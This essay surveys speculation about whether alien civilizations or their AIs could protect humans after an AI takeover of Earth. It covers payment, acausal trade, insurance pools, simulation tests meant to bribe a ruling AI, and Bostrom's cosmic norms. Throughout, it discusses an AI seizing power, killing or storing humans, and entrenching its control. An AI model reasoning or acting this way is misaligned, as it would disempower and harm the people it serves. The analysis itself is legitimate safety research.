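# Whether other civilizations could protect humans ruled by an AI

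## The situation: a ruling AI, the humans under it and a civilization from elsewhere

Researchers who study AI risk have speculated about whether a civilization from elsewhere in the universe could protect humans from an AI that had taken control of Earth. In this scenario, an AI built on Earth seizes power and keeps some humans alive, or keeps records from which it could revive them. It then spreads to other stars and eventually meets another civilization or that civilization's own AI. Researchers who take the scenario seriously disagree about what the other civilization or its AI would do. They might trade for better treatment of the humans, threaten or fight on their behalf, or take no interest in them.

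The *ruling AI* is the AI, or group of AIs, that has taken power from humans and controls Earth and anywhere else it later settles. *Subjugated humans* are the humans who survive under it, with no power over their collective future.

### How humans could survive and still lose power for good

An AI with no interest in humans would probably kill them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Such an AI could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and humans would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect its output. It would also have a motive to remove humans, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build a competitor. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The remaining horses survive because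 some people enjoy having them around. Humans would therefore survive under a ruling AI only if its preferences or its circumstances gave it a reason to keep them alive.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks a ruling AI would more likely than not have a reason to keep humans alive. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, and he puts the chance of complete extinction at around 25 percent. These are personal judgements from what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures deserve little weight and his reasoning matters more. He estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight motive might be enough. The AI might care about humans a little, or somebody else with power might compensate it for sparing them. Neither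 motive would give the survivors their power back, and Greenblatt stresses that humans would lose control of the future even if nobody died.

The loss could be permanent. Human tyrannies end because rulers die, heirs want different things, subjects revolt and neighbours invade. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. He imagines a dominant government that assigns an AI to enforce a constitution forever. The government stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident destroys it, and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions still hold the same goals. It could also design its future citizens to approve of the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. MacAskill is describing human rulers, but a ruling AI could use the same methods to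 keep itself in power.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI's values would stay fixed. He points out that firms, clubs and cities can outlive all their members and still change their values a great deal, and that software decays even though nothing forces it to die. If he is right, a ruling AI's goals might drift. That would offer the humans little security, because they could not steer the drift and it might leave them worse off.

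Hanson also objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would have to face competition from expanding aliens. MacAskill lists outsiders among the things that can upset a ruler's plans, though he means other countries. If an AI has no rival on Earth, a civilization from elsewhere is one of the few things that could still change its behaviour, because that civilization would have resources and weapons the AI does not control.

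### Who might arrive

An *outside power* is a civilization that arose independently of humanity. Its rulers might be a living species, an AI that faithfully serves the species that built it, or an AI that has replaced its makers. These three kinds could look much the same from a distance, since all of them would probably explore space with machines, but the difference between them could be large for subjugated humans.

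A living species that had built advanced AI and kept control of it might sympathize with humans for having lost control of theirs, although an alien species may not feel anything like pity. An AI faithful to its makers would act on whatever concern, if any, they had for strangers, and it could keep doing so long after individual makers had died. An AI that had replaced its makers is the hardest case, because it would have done to them roughly what the ruling AI did to humans. It would have no obvious reason to object, and it might prefer that nobody enforced a rule against such takeovers.

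Even so, an AI that ignored its makers' wishes in most respects could still place some small value on other minds. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that at least some powerful beings, including AIs, care about things like human survival. He offers this as an impression and gives no data for it.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model civilizations that spread fast, last long and visibly alter the regions they control. They argue that competition favours groups that expand, largely regardless of what the individuals in those groups want. On this account, the civilizations a ruling AI met at a distant frontier would be the ones that had expanded, rather than a fair sample of all civilizations. Their success at expanding would be little evidence that they were kind to strangers. A civilization that stayed on its home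 planet might be gentler, but it would have little to offer a ruling AI or threaten it with.

### How an outside power could matter

*Contact* is the point at which the ruling AI and an outside power can exchange messages, goods or attacks. A *patron* is an outside power that pays, bargains or threatens in order to improve the humans' condition.

A patron could offer the ruling AI territory, energy or useful knowledge in return for treating the humans better, or for handing them over to live in the patron's own territory. It could instead threaten to refuse peace or trade unless the humans were treated better, which would work only if the ruling AI believed the threat. If the patron fought, it would have to try to capture the places where the humans are, which would put them at some risk. Fighting could also consume a ruinous amount of the patron's resources if war between such powers is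 *defence-dominant*, meaning that defending takes far fewer resources than attacking.

Another civilization could also influence how a ruling AI treats humans before it arrives, or even if it never does. An AI that expects to meet a powerful civilization one day might treat its humans well as a precaution. This is the only form of influence that could begin on the day of the takeover, when the AI decides whether to keep anyone alive. It is also the most fragile, because it depends only on what the AI believes about beings it has never observed.

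Some civilizations would never make contact, perhaps because they are so far away that the expansion of space prevents any signal from crossing the distance. Greenblatt still counts them as possible protectors through what decision theorists call *acausal trade*, an exchange between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does in return. A distant civilization might use a little of its territory to make something the ruling AI values, because it predicts that the AI will spare humans in exchange. Neither side could check that the other had kept the bargain.

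Arguments about civilizations that the ruling AI never meets depend heavily on how it reasons, and Greenblatt concedes that it might not care about such arrangements. The AI would find an offer or a fleet at the frontier harder to disregard. When civilizations do meet, the uncertainty is more about distance, speed, how much a war would use up or destroy, and how long the humans would have to wait.

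### The timing problem

Hanson and colleagues estimate that humanity's descendants could meet another expanding civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A much earlier meeting is unlikely. In one of their scenarios, where civilizations spread at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is about one percent. Messages could arrive somewhat sooner, since light travels faster than any civilization can expand, but the faster the two sides expand, the less time there would be between first message and meeting.

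The early end of the range from Hanson and colleagues is 200 million years, roughly the time since the first mammals appeared. That is more than 600,000 times as long as the period covered by Greenblatt's figure for extinction, which is only the first 300 years after a takeover. A ruling AI could spare every person alive at the takeover and still have no humans left by the time another civilization arrived. Any humans alive then will exist because the AI deliberately kept humanity going, and they might exist in several forms.

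The most familiar arrangement is a living population on a preserved Earth. Greenblatt also describes a less demanding one, in which the AI ruins the oceans and the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter. Either population would need management on an unprecedented scale. Over such a long period, humans would evolve into something else unless the AI controlled their breeding or their genes. Hanson and colleagues also estimate that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years. If contact came late in the range they give for it, the AI would have had to move the population or repair the planet.

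Humans might instead persist as software that reproduces the working of their particular brains. Greenblatt expects this to take fewer resources than keeping bodies alive. MacAskill notes that digital beings do not age and could continue indefinitely with proper maintenance. But whoever maintains the software can also edit it, slow it down or switch it off. People also disagree about whether a copy made without permission counts as survival. Greenblatt classes it as a death if the person would reject it on reflection.

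A ruling AI could also keep *brain scans*, records detailed enough to revive a person or to run that person as software. A stored scan needs no food, no habitable planet and very little energy. It has no experiences in storage, so it can't suffer or benefit until somebody runs it. If a ruling AI thought a future visitor might want humans, scans would take the fewest resources to keep. How the scanned people fared would then depend on who revived them and for what purpose.

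The delay also limits what a patron could repair. A patron from outside that arrived after 500 million years might secure good conditions from then on, and it might bring back people whose scans had survived. It could not have protected living populations or running minds during the wait, unless the ruling AI had treated them better all along because it expected such a power to arrive.

### What the evidence consists of

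Nobody has observed a civilization from elsewhere. Decades of searches have detected no artificial signal, which *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) treats as a strong constraint on how common and how long-lived technological civilizations can be. Astronomers do take seriously the possibility of civilizations that have spread across many galaxies, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the traces that alien technology might leave, discusses them as something to look for.

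There is more than one possible explanation for why we see no other civilizations. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) models self-spreading machines that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, with launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Such machines would have filled half the universe by now if launches were more common than about one per million galaxies, so Kipping concludes that such aggressive spreading must be very rare. Hanson and colleagues think that expanding civilizations may already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. They argue that we don't see these civilizations because they expand so quickly that any close enough to be visible would probably have reached us already, leaving no room for humans to appear. MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50 percent that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos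 if all life on Earth died out. A ruling AI might therefore go a very long time without meeting another civilization.

Even a reliable forecast of contact would not establish how an outside civilization would treat humans ruled by an AI. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what expanding civilizations do once they meet, and allow for both war and peaceful borders. Any claim about how the humans would be treated has to rest on argument, the physics of travel and war, simplified models, and comparisons with how human states have treated one another's subjects.

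### Three views and the questions that divide them

One view is that some outsider the ruling AI meets will care enough about humans to offer the AI something in exchange for keeping them alive or comfortable. Greenblatt holds a cautious version, in which trade with aliens is one of several reasons an AI might spare humans, and a small fraction of aliens willing to make that trade could be enough.

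A different view is that the ruling AI would behave well even before it meets more powerful civilizations, because it expects them to judge it by how it treated the weak. This view draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that the most powerful civilizations might share rules, which he calls *cosmic norms*, and expect newcomers to follow them.

Sceptics reply that outsiders would mostly not care about humans, or would not act if they did. Soares leans this way. He doubts that the universe is full of minds who would punish an AI for betraying its makers, but he accepts that friendly aliens might buy stored brain scans.

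Much of this disagreement depends on what force could achieve against a ruling AI that has had millions of years to fortify its territory. If an attack could not succeed, a patron would have to bargain, and it would matter what the two expanding powers wanted from each other at their *border*, the region where their territories meet. It would also matter whether the humans had any *standing* there. Either power might treat them as a party whose claims count, or both might regard them only as something to trade.

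## The view that other civilizations would pay for human survival

### What survival would cost the ruling AI

The case for payment starts from the claim that a ruling AI would give up very little by keeping humans alive. Greenblatt estimates the loss at under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, mostly from delay. An AI that used Earth as its first industrial base would soon make the planet unlivable, so it would have to pause its expansion while it moved people into shelters. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

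A delay matters to the AI because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or roughly one part in five billion of everything reachable. A year's delay loses more if other civilizations are also claiming territory, but Matolcsi puts that loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. Even at that rate, a month's delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of its eventual resources, in line with Greenblatt's figure for keeping people physically alive.

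Greenblatt's figure for *uploads*, people run as software from brain scans, is about a trillionth. The AI would still have to pause while it scanned everyone, and he later commented that this would take about as long as moving people into shelters. Uploading may therefore save less than the two figures suggest. After the first few decades, the humans' upkeep would take a negligible share of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving them a whole star would take far less than 10^-20.

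In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that a trillionth of what humanity now has to spend is about $100 a year for the entire species. He thinks most societies would willingly spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. An outside civilization that cared this little about humans could still pay for their survival.

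### How much of the forecast rests on payment

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction combines several guesses. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at 85 percent, whether because it cares about them or because it is paid. He then puts the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at 20 percent. The AI might value the near future too highly to accept even a month's delay, several AIs might be racing one another with none able to pause, or the AI might neglect the task because it is so minor. Together these guesses give roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

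Some AIs would care much more than that, and others would not rush to build, so Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion wipes humans out at 15 percent. He adds about four points for AIs that want to kill people or do something as bad to them, and about five for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which brings the average across all cases to about half of all people.

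Outside payment affects this calculation mainly through the 85 percent. A buyer could compensate the AI for a short delay, but an AI fighting for control of Earth would be unlikely to accept a greater risk of losing for a small fee later. Greenblatt similarly argues that slight motives of any kind might stop the AI from killing people by accident once it has won, but would do little for the people who stood in its way.

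When a commenter asked how much of the motive came from trade and how much from the AI's own concern, Greenblatt guessed 60 percent trade and 40 percent concern, but said he didn't know. He later estimated a roughly 35 percent chance that the AI would itself care enough about humans to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on them, and about a 75 percent chance that trade would give it a reason to. The second estimate assumes that the AI takes bargains with distant parties seriously and that nobody offers it more for a different outcome.

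If both assumptions held and the two motives were independent, the AI would have at least one of them about 84 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without payment. A large part of Greenblatt's hope for human survival therefore depends on payers whom nobody has observed. The motives probably aren't independent. He agrees that if humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue strangers, that would be evidence against both caring AIs and caring buyers. By the time he gave these figures, he had also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to 35 percent.

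### A billionth is still a lot of stars

A billionth of the reachable universe is large in absolute terms. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if a galaxy has a hundred billion. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents. The shopper spends the whole budget on peaches rather than setting aside one percent for apples, and an AI with a slight preference for a living Earth would likewise take the stars.

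Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a small share of whatever it has. He thinks humans often behave like this, since few would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. But he concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive for their own sake.

The objection is stronger against the hope that the AI will care about humans than against the hope that someone will compensate it for sparing them. An AI that wants only stars will still give up 25 billion of them if it expects to receive 50 billion in return. But a token gift would no longer be enough, and the offer would also have to make up for the AI's doubts that it would ever be compensated. If the AI thought it had a one-in-ten chance of ever meeting a willing buyer, the buyer would have to offer more than ten times what the AI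 had lost.

The delay further increases how much other civilizations would have to offer. The AI loses the stars at the takeover but gets nothing in return until contact, which Hanson and colleagues estimate is unlikely to come for 200 million years. An AI that discounted the future even slightly each year would turn down any offer of a realistic size.

### Selling brain scans to aliens

Storing people's brain states would avoid most of this expense. Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone, but in the discussion below his essay he agreed that it might plausibly save people's brain states first and sell them to aliens. The AI would not have to know who would come or what they would want, because even a small chance of a sale would justify the storage.

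Soares does not think humans have made a deal here. To strike a deal, they would need something the AI valued and the ability to withhold it if the AI cheated. In this story they have neither. They have built an AI that killed them, and they have no say over the buyer, the terms or what happens after the sale. Their future depends on what Soares calls the competence and compassion of aliens, who must have kept power in their own part of the universe and be willing to use some of it to help strangers. The AI contributes only a willingness to sell to the good outcome, and it would be just as willing to sell to someone cruel.

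The two versions differ in what a buyer would receive. If the AI had kept humans alive, as Greenblatt hopes, the buyer would find living people, though after hundreds of millions of years they would be remote descendants of those who survived the takeover. If the AI had kept scans, the buyer could revive the people who were alive when it seized power. They would have no experience of the time between, and would wake among aliens, long after everything they knew was gone. A buyer could also keep the scans as an archive and study them without ever running any, which Greenblatt counts as death.

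A commenter who writes as Raemon argued that the AI would choose to scan humans rather than keep them alive, because scans would suit nearly all buyers. Some would prefer an untouched copy of humanity to a population stunted by millions of years in poor conditions. Others would be curious about humans without caring how they fared. A buyer who wanted a living population could rebuild one from a scan. Keeping people alive would appeal to a much narrower group who care about an unbroken human history and would pay extra for it.

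Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that those humans consider as bad as death. He expects many payers to be motivated by what humans want, which for most people includes staying physically alive. The AI could keep them alive using only slightly more resources than it would take to scan them. He also points out that running an upload takes so few resources that almost any motive to run one would be enough.

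Raemon has the better argument if the AI sells to other civilizations when it meets them, because it has to decide what to keep long before it knows what they want, and scans leave it the most options. Greenblatt's reply works better for payers who can make the AI's reward depend on how people lived in the meantime.

Another drawback for people stored as scans is that they can be copied. Soares asks what survival would mean if the AI sold several copies of the same person, or if the buyers distorted a mind before reviving it. A kind buyer might give one copy an excellent life without helping the others. To protect a person completely, the buyer would have to buy every copy and pay the AI to promise not to make more, and the buyer couldn't easily check whether the AI kept that promise.

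### Payment by civilizations the AI never meets

Acausal trade could in principle protect people as soon as an AI took over. A distant civilization that had kept control of its own AI would adopt a rule of rewarding AIs that seize power elsewhere only if they spare their makers. The ruling AI on Earth would have to infer, without receiving a message, that some civilizations probably follow this rule.

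For this to work, the AI must care about things it cannot observe, and what the distant civilization gives in return must depend on what the AI does. Otherwise, the AI would have no reason to behave well. The AI must also reason this through early enough. Greenblatt notes that the AI gives up the most by sparing humans during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilizations.

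Matolcsi proposes a version that requires less abstract reasoning. He imagines that in another branch of history, as described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, humans keep control of AI and settle a large part of their universe. An alien civilization could play the same role. The settlers run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and whenever an AI takes over in one, they watch what it does.

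To pass the test, the simulated AI must prevent rival AIs from appearing, leave the humans unharmed and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the settlers reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, while an AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

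An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is being tested. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one planet, Earth, with probability 1 − p. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare them whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is more than one in eleven.

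Matolcsi accepts that the real loss may be a year's delay rather than one planet, and that the reward would have to rise to match. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources, which is ten times his highest estimate of the loss from a year's delay. He would also vary the reward according to how the AI treated humans. An AI that killed everyone but ran them as uploads would get two planets, and one that killed some people while taking over would lose part of the full ten-planet reward. He admits that this deduction would not stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning.

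Matolcsi says that the plan contains no trick, despite the essay's title. Humans who succeeded would be paying for humans who failed, and he regards the scheme as equivalent to acausal trade. Soares agrees, and concludes that the simulations add nothing, because an AI that cares about the world beyond its own experience will consider how much the payers are offering in total, which doesn't depend on the number of simulated copies of itself. Matolcsi keeps the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason so well, and a strong chance of being inside a test might influence it more than a theoretical bargain. He acknowledges that such an AI might also dismiss the whole idea and keep the planet.

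One commenter objected that a victorious AI could also run simulations, rewarding younger versions of itself for ignoring humans. If humans rarely win, AIs would have far more resources for this than humans do. Matolcsi answers that the reward takes most of the resources. An AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up ten of them to gain one, but people who badly want Earth to survive would accept that trade. This reply seems right for an AI with such simple goals, though it would not cover one with a special reason to want Earth.

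### An insurance pool among civilizations

In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Greenblatt defended an arrangement that would also serve the payers' own interests, though a civilization that had already kept control of its AI might see the payments as charity. Civilizations that don't yet know whether they will keep control could all adopt the policy that, if they do, they will pay the AIs that took over elsewhere to spare their makers, provided that those makers would have done the same. Each civilization would give up a little of its future if it kept control in exchange for some protection if it didn't.

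Soares restated the proposal as a sum. Suppose that every successful civilization spends one millionth of its resources on the pool, and that only one member in a thousand succeeds. Each payer then has about a thousand failures to cover, which leaves a billionth for each. Suppose further that the AIs demand a thousand times the basic price, to make up for distance, transaction costs and rival offers. The humans' share is then

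10^-6 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-12,

or one trillionth of a universe's resources.

This share, about a trillionth, would just cover Greenblatt's figure for uploads. His upper figure for keeping people physically alive is a billionth, a thousand times more, so on these assumptions the pool might save people only as uploads. The humans' share would rise to about a billionth with a modest change in the assumptions, such as about half of the members succeeding or each payer giving a thousandth of its resources.

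Soares's main doubt is about the success rate. An insurance pool works when its members' misfortunes are unrelated, but failures to control AI may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the problem is easy and nearly every civilization solves it, and a 90 percent chance that it is so hard that only one in a billion does. The average success rate is then about a tenth, but this overstates how many civilizations could pay when humans need the insurance, because humans will need it mainly if the problem is hard. In that case the sum comes to 10^-18, a million times too little even for uploads.

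Greenblatt accepts that failures are correlated but doubts that they are correlated so strongly. The calculation assumes that one in a thousand similar civilizations would keep control in the worst tenth of the possibilities, and he expects that more would even then. Nobody has any data on this. The disagreement is about whether success depends mostly on the difficulty of the problem, which every civilization shares, or on luck and local politics, which vary.

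More capable aliens would be better insurers, but they have less reason to join an insurance agreement. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. Greenblatt replies that the smoker should have joined at age ten. Before any civilization knows how capable it is, each has reason to want the agreement. He thinks a rational civilization should act on the policy it would have chosen then, even after learning that it was lucky. Some decision theorists defend this principle, usually under the name *updateless decision theory*.

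Soares thinks some civilizations that succeed will probably pay to rescue the versions of themselves that failed, but he doubts that they would extend this to humans. To do so, a capable civilization would have to ignore how capable it is, and Soares thinks this fact is too closely tied to its ability to reason to be set aside. He likens the offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print. Greenblatt answers that humans would not be deceiving anyone, because they too might succeed and have to pay. This is a fair answer for civilizations whose prospects look similar to humanity's, but it gives a civilization little reason to take part if it could see from the start that it would succeed.

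### Why pay for humans in particular?

Even a generous civilization would have other uses for its resources. Soares points out that it could create flourishing lives in its own territory without paying an AI. If it cared about the dead, it could recreate them on its own computers in *rescue simulations*, again without paying. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay said he might prefer to rebuild Earth in his own universe for the same reason. Promises made now also would not bind anyone later. Another commenter compared them to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up.

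Matolcsi admits the difficulty but has tried to commit himself anyway. He says that if humanity succeeds and no serious new objection appears, he will remember how frightening the present was and use a significant part of his own resources for the scheme. Many people already think it would be worth giving up a few spare planets to save Earth in another world, and the scheme doesn't need everyone's support, because even a small minority of a civilization that controlled galaxies would have enough resources for it. He also thinks there would be little competition for Earth, since beings that want matter for other purposes can get it anywhere, and only those who care about humans have a reason to want this planet left alone.

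A civilization that wants to pay for these humans' survival must also work out that they existed. From far away, it could imagine a vast number of species that might have arisen and lost control of an AI, most of which never existed. Each bit of uncertainty doubles the number of equally plausible candidates, so N bits leave 2^N of them. If the civilization divides its budget equally among them, the real humans receive only 2^-N of it.

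Ten bits of uncertainty cut the share by a factor of about a thousand. Seventy-five bits cut it to 2^-75, about 2.6 × 10^-23. Soares uses 75 bits because a payer that spent its entire universe at that rate could barely buy the humans a single star. If it spent only a millionth of its universe, which is the insurance pool's budget, they would get a millionth of a star. He originally guessed that even a superintelligence would have more than 50 bits of uncertainty left after a great deal of work, and said that 1,000 would not surprise him.

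The flaw Matolcsi found in this argument is that the AI is uncertain too. He imagines two AIs, one in the real world that wants paperclips and one in a simulation that wants corkscrews. Neither knows whether its world is real. An AI that spares its makers' planet gains ten real planets if it is in the simulation and loses one if it is in the real world. Each AI gives the two possibilities even odds, so it expects to gain four and a half planets by sparing its makers. Both therefore spare them, even though the simulators never learn that the real AI wants paperclips or that the humans it rules exist.

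After a private exchange that began with a proposed bet, Soares conceded that payers do not have to identify the right AI, as long as the AIs they simulate have the same range of goals as real ones and cannot tell that they are simulated. He still thinks that a superintelligence would be very hard to fool, and that payers would lose most of their buying power if it recognized the simulation. The 2^-N calculation still applies to a payer that wants to recreate particular people whose records are gone.

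Soares also conceded that civilizations could avoid the guesswork by watching real species in their own region until one lost control of an AI. But a civilization close enough to do that could introduce itself to the AI and offer it a star in exchange for the humans who made it, with no need to hide and set tests. Soares concludes that the elaborate schemes amount to the AI selling humans to aliens it actually meets. Matolcsi still wants some simulations, because they might protect people where no friendly aliens are within reach.

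If Soares is right, the humans' fate depends less on insurance than on which aliens are nearby. He observes that people who say they would rescue aliens from a hostile AI rarely add that the aliens must have been willing to do the same for humans. He takes this as a sign that such rescues would come from compassion rather than an agreement. A compassionate buyer might give humans roughly the life they would choose. Other buyers would have their own reasons, and Soares expects them to outnumber the compassionate ones, so he thinks any future the scanned humans had would more likely be strange than good.

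## The view that an AI would treat humans well because it expects to be judged

Another argument for sparing humans relies on the AI's self-interest. An outside power with no interest in humans might still want to know how the AI would behave as a neighbour, and the AI's treatment of its makers would be some evidence. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to treat humans well from the day it took over.

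### The argument for restraint

The argument starts from the AI's uncertainty about whether it will one day meet other civilizations or their AIs, when they would appear, and how they would reason. They don't have to exist for this uncertainty to affect the AI's behavior, as long as it gives some weight to the possibility of meeting them.

Another civilization deciding whether to trade with the AI, share a border with it or join others against it would have little to judge it by, because humans might be the only other intelligent beings the AI had ever dealt with. If the AI had wiped them out, the other civilization might conclude that it drops any restraint as soon as it can. *Alignment by default* suggests that alien AIs might consider an AI that had exterminated its creators so untrustworthy that they would kill it on sight.

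Killing humans is also irreversible, so an AI that did it couldn't put things right if it later met somebody who cared about them. Sparing them would leave it able to kill them later if it learned that nobody cared. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, presented reasons of this kind directly to future AIs in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021).

Finally, Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Suppose the AI sees a 10 percent chance of meeting a powerful civilization, and a 10 percent chance that such a civilization would care how it had treated humans. Killing them would then have a 1 percent chance of bringing a penalty. If that penalty were only a ten-thousandth of the AI's resources, the expected loss would be one part in a million, over a thousand times what the AI would lose by sparing them. The comparison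 changes if the AI discounts the distant future, or if it fears that humans might build a rival AI or side with another civilization.

These reasons may not protect many people. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023) also urged future AIs to keep their options open by preserving humanity, and one commenter worried that such appeals might replace extinction with lives not worth living. A reply with almost the same title accepted that an AI might have valid reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive today. A small colony would keep the AI's options open, and stored brain scans might too. The argument from reputation requires more, because a newcomer would look at how the AI had actually treated people.

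### How the AI's way of reasoning changes the conclusion

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice rational, and the case for restraint is stronger on some accounts than on others.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the act that will cause the best results. An AI that followed it would spare humans if it expected to meet someone who would treat it better for having done so. If it explored its surroundings and concluded that nobody was coming, or that the newcomers wouldn't care how it had treated humans, it would lose that reason and could kill the humans.

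*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that the AI would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If the AI expected AIs that get along with their neighbours to prosper, it could favour sparing humans, because doing so would suggest that it was that kind of AI. But it could favour killing humans if it believed that ruthless and efficient AIs are the ones that survive.

*Functional decision theory* tells an agent to choose as if it were choosing for everyone who reasons as it does. An AI that followed this theory might reason that if it spares the weak, similar AIs elsewhere will too. It could benefit, because it might one day meet something much stronger than itself. This is the most favourable case for humans, since the AI would have a reason to spare them even if no newcomer ever found out. But the AI would be just as safe under a narrower policy, in which AIs spare weaker AIs and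 do as they like with everyone else. To have a reason to spare humans, it would have to believe that the beings it hoped to influence would not adopt the narrower policy.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

An AI would have more reason to expect judgement if powerful civilizations already shared rules of conduct. Nick Bostrom argues that they might in his draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He uses *cosmic host* to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host could be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

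Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several separate ways it could. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite, as some of the simplest models that fit astronomical observations imply, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, and a finite but immense universe would probably contain many. Some theories in physics also predict a vast number of other universes. Humans might also create the host by building superintelligence.

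He is much less confident about the observable universe, where he thinks other civilizations are "arguably not even likely". A ruling AI could therefore accept that a cosmic host exists and still doubt that it would ever meet any of its members.

Members of the host might want similar things because similar pressures shaped them. Bostrom suggests that societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might settle on similar values. Members who still disagreed could develop norms by dealing with one another, as human groups do, or by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies might favour a common rule, just as two countries at war can both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

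The host could also influence places it doesn't control, for example through acausal trade with whoever lives there. Some places will come within its reach later, when civilizations meet or when a young civilization builds a superintelligence that joins the host. The operators of a simulation might be able to intervene at any time but choose not to. Bostrom compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but won't inject the child with a serum to guarantee it.

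Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the cosmic norms. He expects it to follow them if the reasons for doing so are prudential, but purely moral reasons would sway it only if it had moral motives. A ruling AI that had just disempowered its makers might not have any, so the hope for humans depends on the prudential reasons.

His paper also doesn't say that cosmic norms would protect an AI's makers. He addresses it to humans who are deciding what kind of AI to build, and he warns them that an exclusive focus on human welfare might be objectionable. He thinks the host would care more about whether a new AI was cooperative than about its particular goals, and that it might prefer an AI that was content with limited resources. Bostrom thinks the host might even prefer that humans fail to control their AI, if most of the host were AIs that had escaped their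 makers' control and all had the same goal. A ruling AI could then follow cosmic norms without treating humans any better.

### What cosmic norms would take

Bostrom's proposal rests on a ladder of assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before:

1. Advanced civilizations reason in a way that we would recognize as rational.
2. At least some of them can coordinate across enormous distances.
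3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away.
4. Those preferences give others a moral or practical reason to comply.
5. A newly built superintelligence can discover what the preferences are.

The argument applies to subjugated humans only if a sixth assumption is also true, that the norms cover how an AI treats its makers. If each of the six had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 12 percent. That would be more than enough reason for an AI to give up a billionth of its resources as a precaution. It would be a much weaker reason to make humans free or prosperous, which could require far more resources.

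The protection would also depend on how the norms arose. Civilizations that meet could develop rules through repeated dealings, but messages between them might take so long that each exchange was almost a one-off. They could check only what happened near their border, so a rule about weapons there would be easier to enforce than one about people living deep inside the AI's territory. If one side were much stronger, it could impose rules and change them whenever it liked.

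A strong civilization might instead influence others through offers and pressure, without governing them. Empires on Earth have often preferred this to direct rule because it took fewer resources. Humans would still depend on a powerful civilization choosing to use its influence on their behalf.

Civilizations that never meet might still arrive at the same rules by reasoning in similar ways. One version of this idea is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL. An agent in a very large universe expects others who think as it does to make similar choices, so it cooperates, expecting them to do the same. This reason to cooperate weakens as the minds become less alike. The minds most like a ruling AI's would probably be other AIs that had taken power from their makers, and few of them would gain from a rule against mistreating makers.

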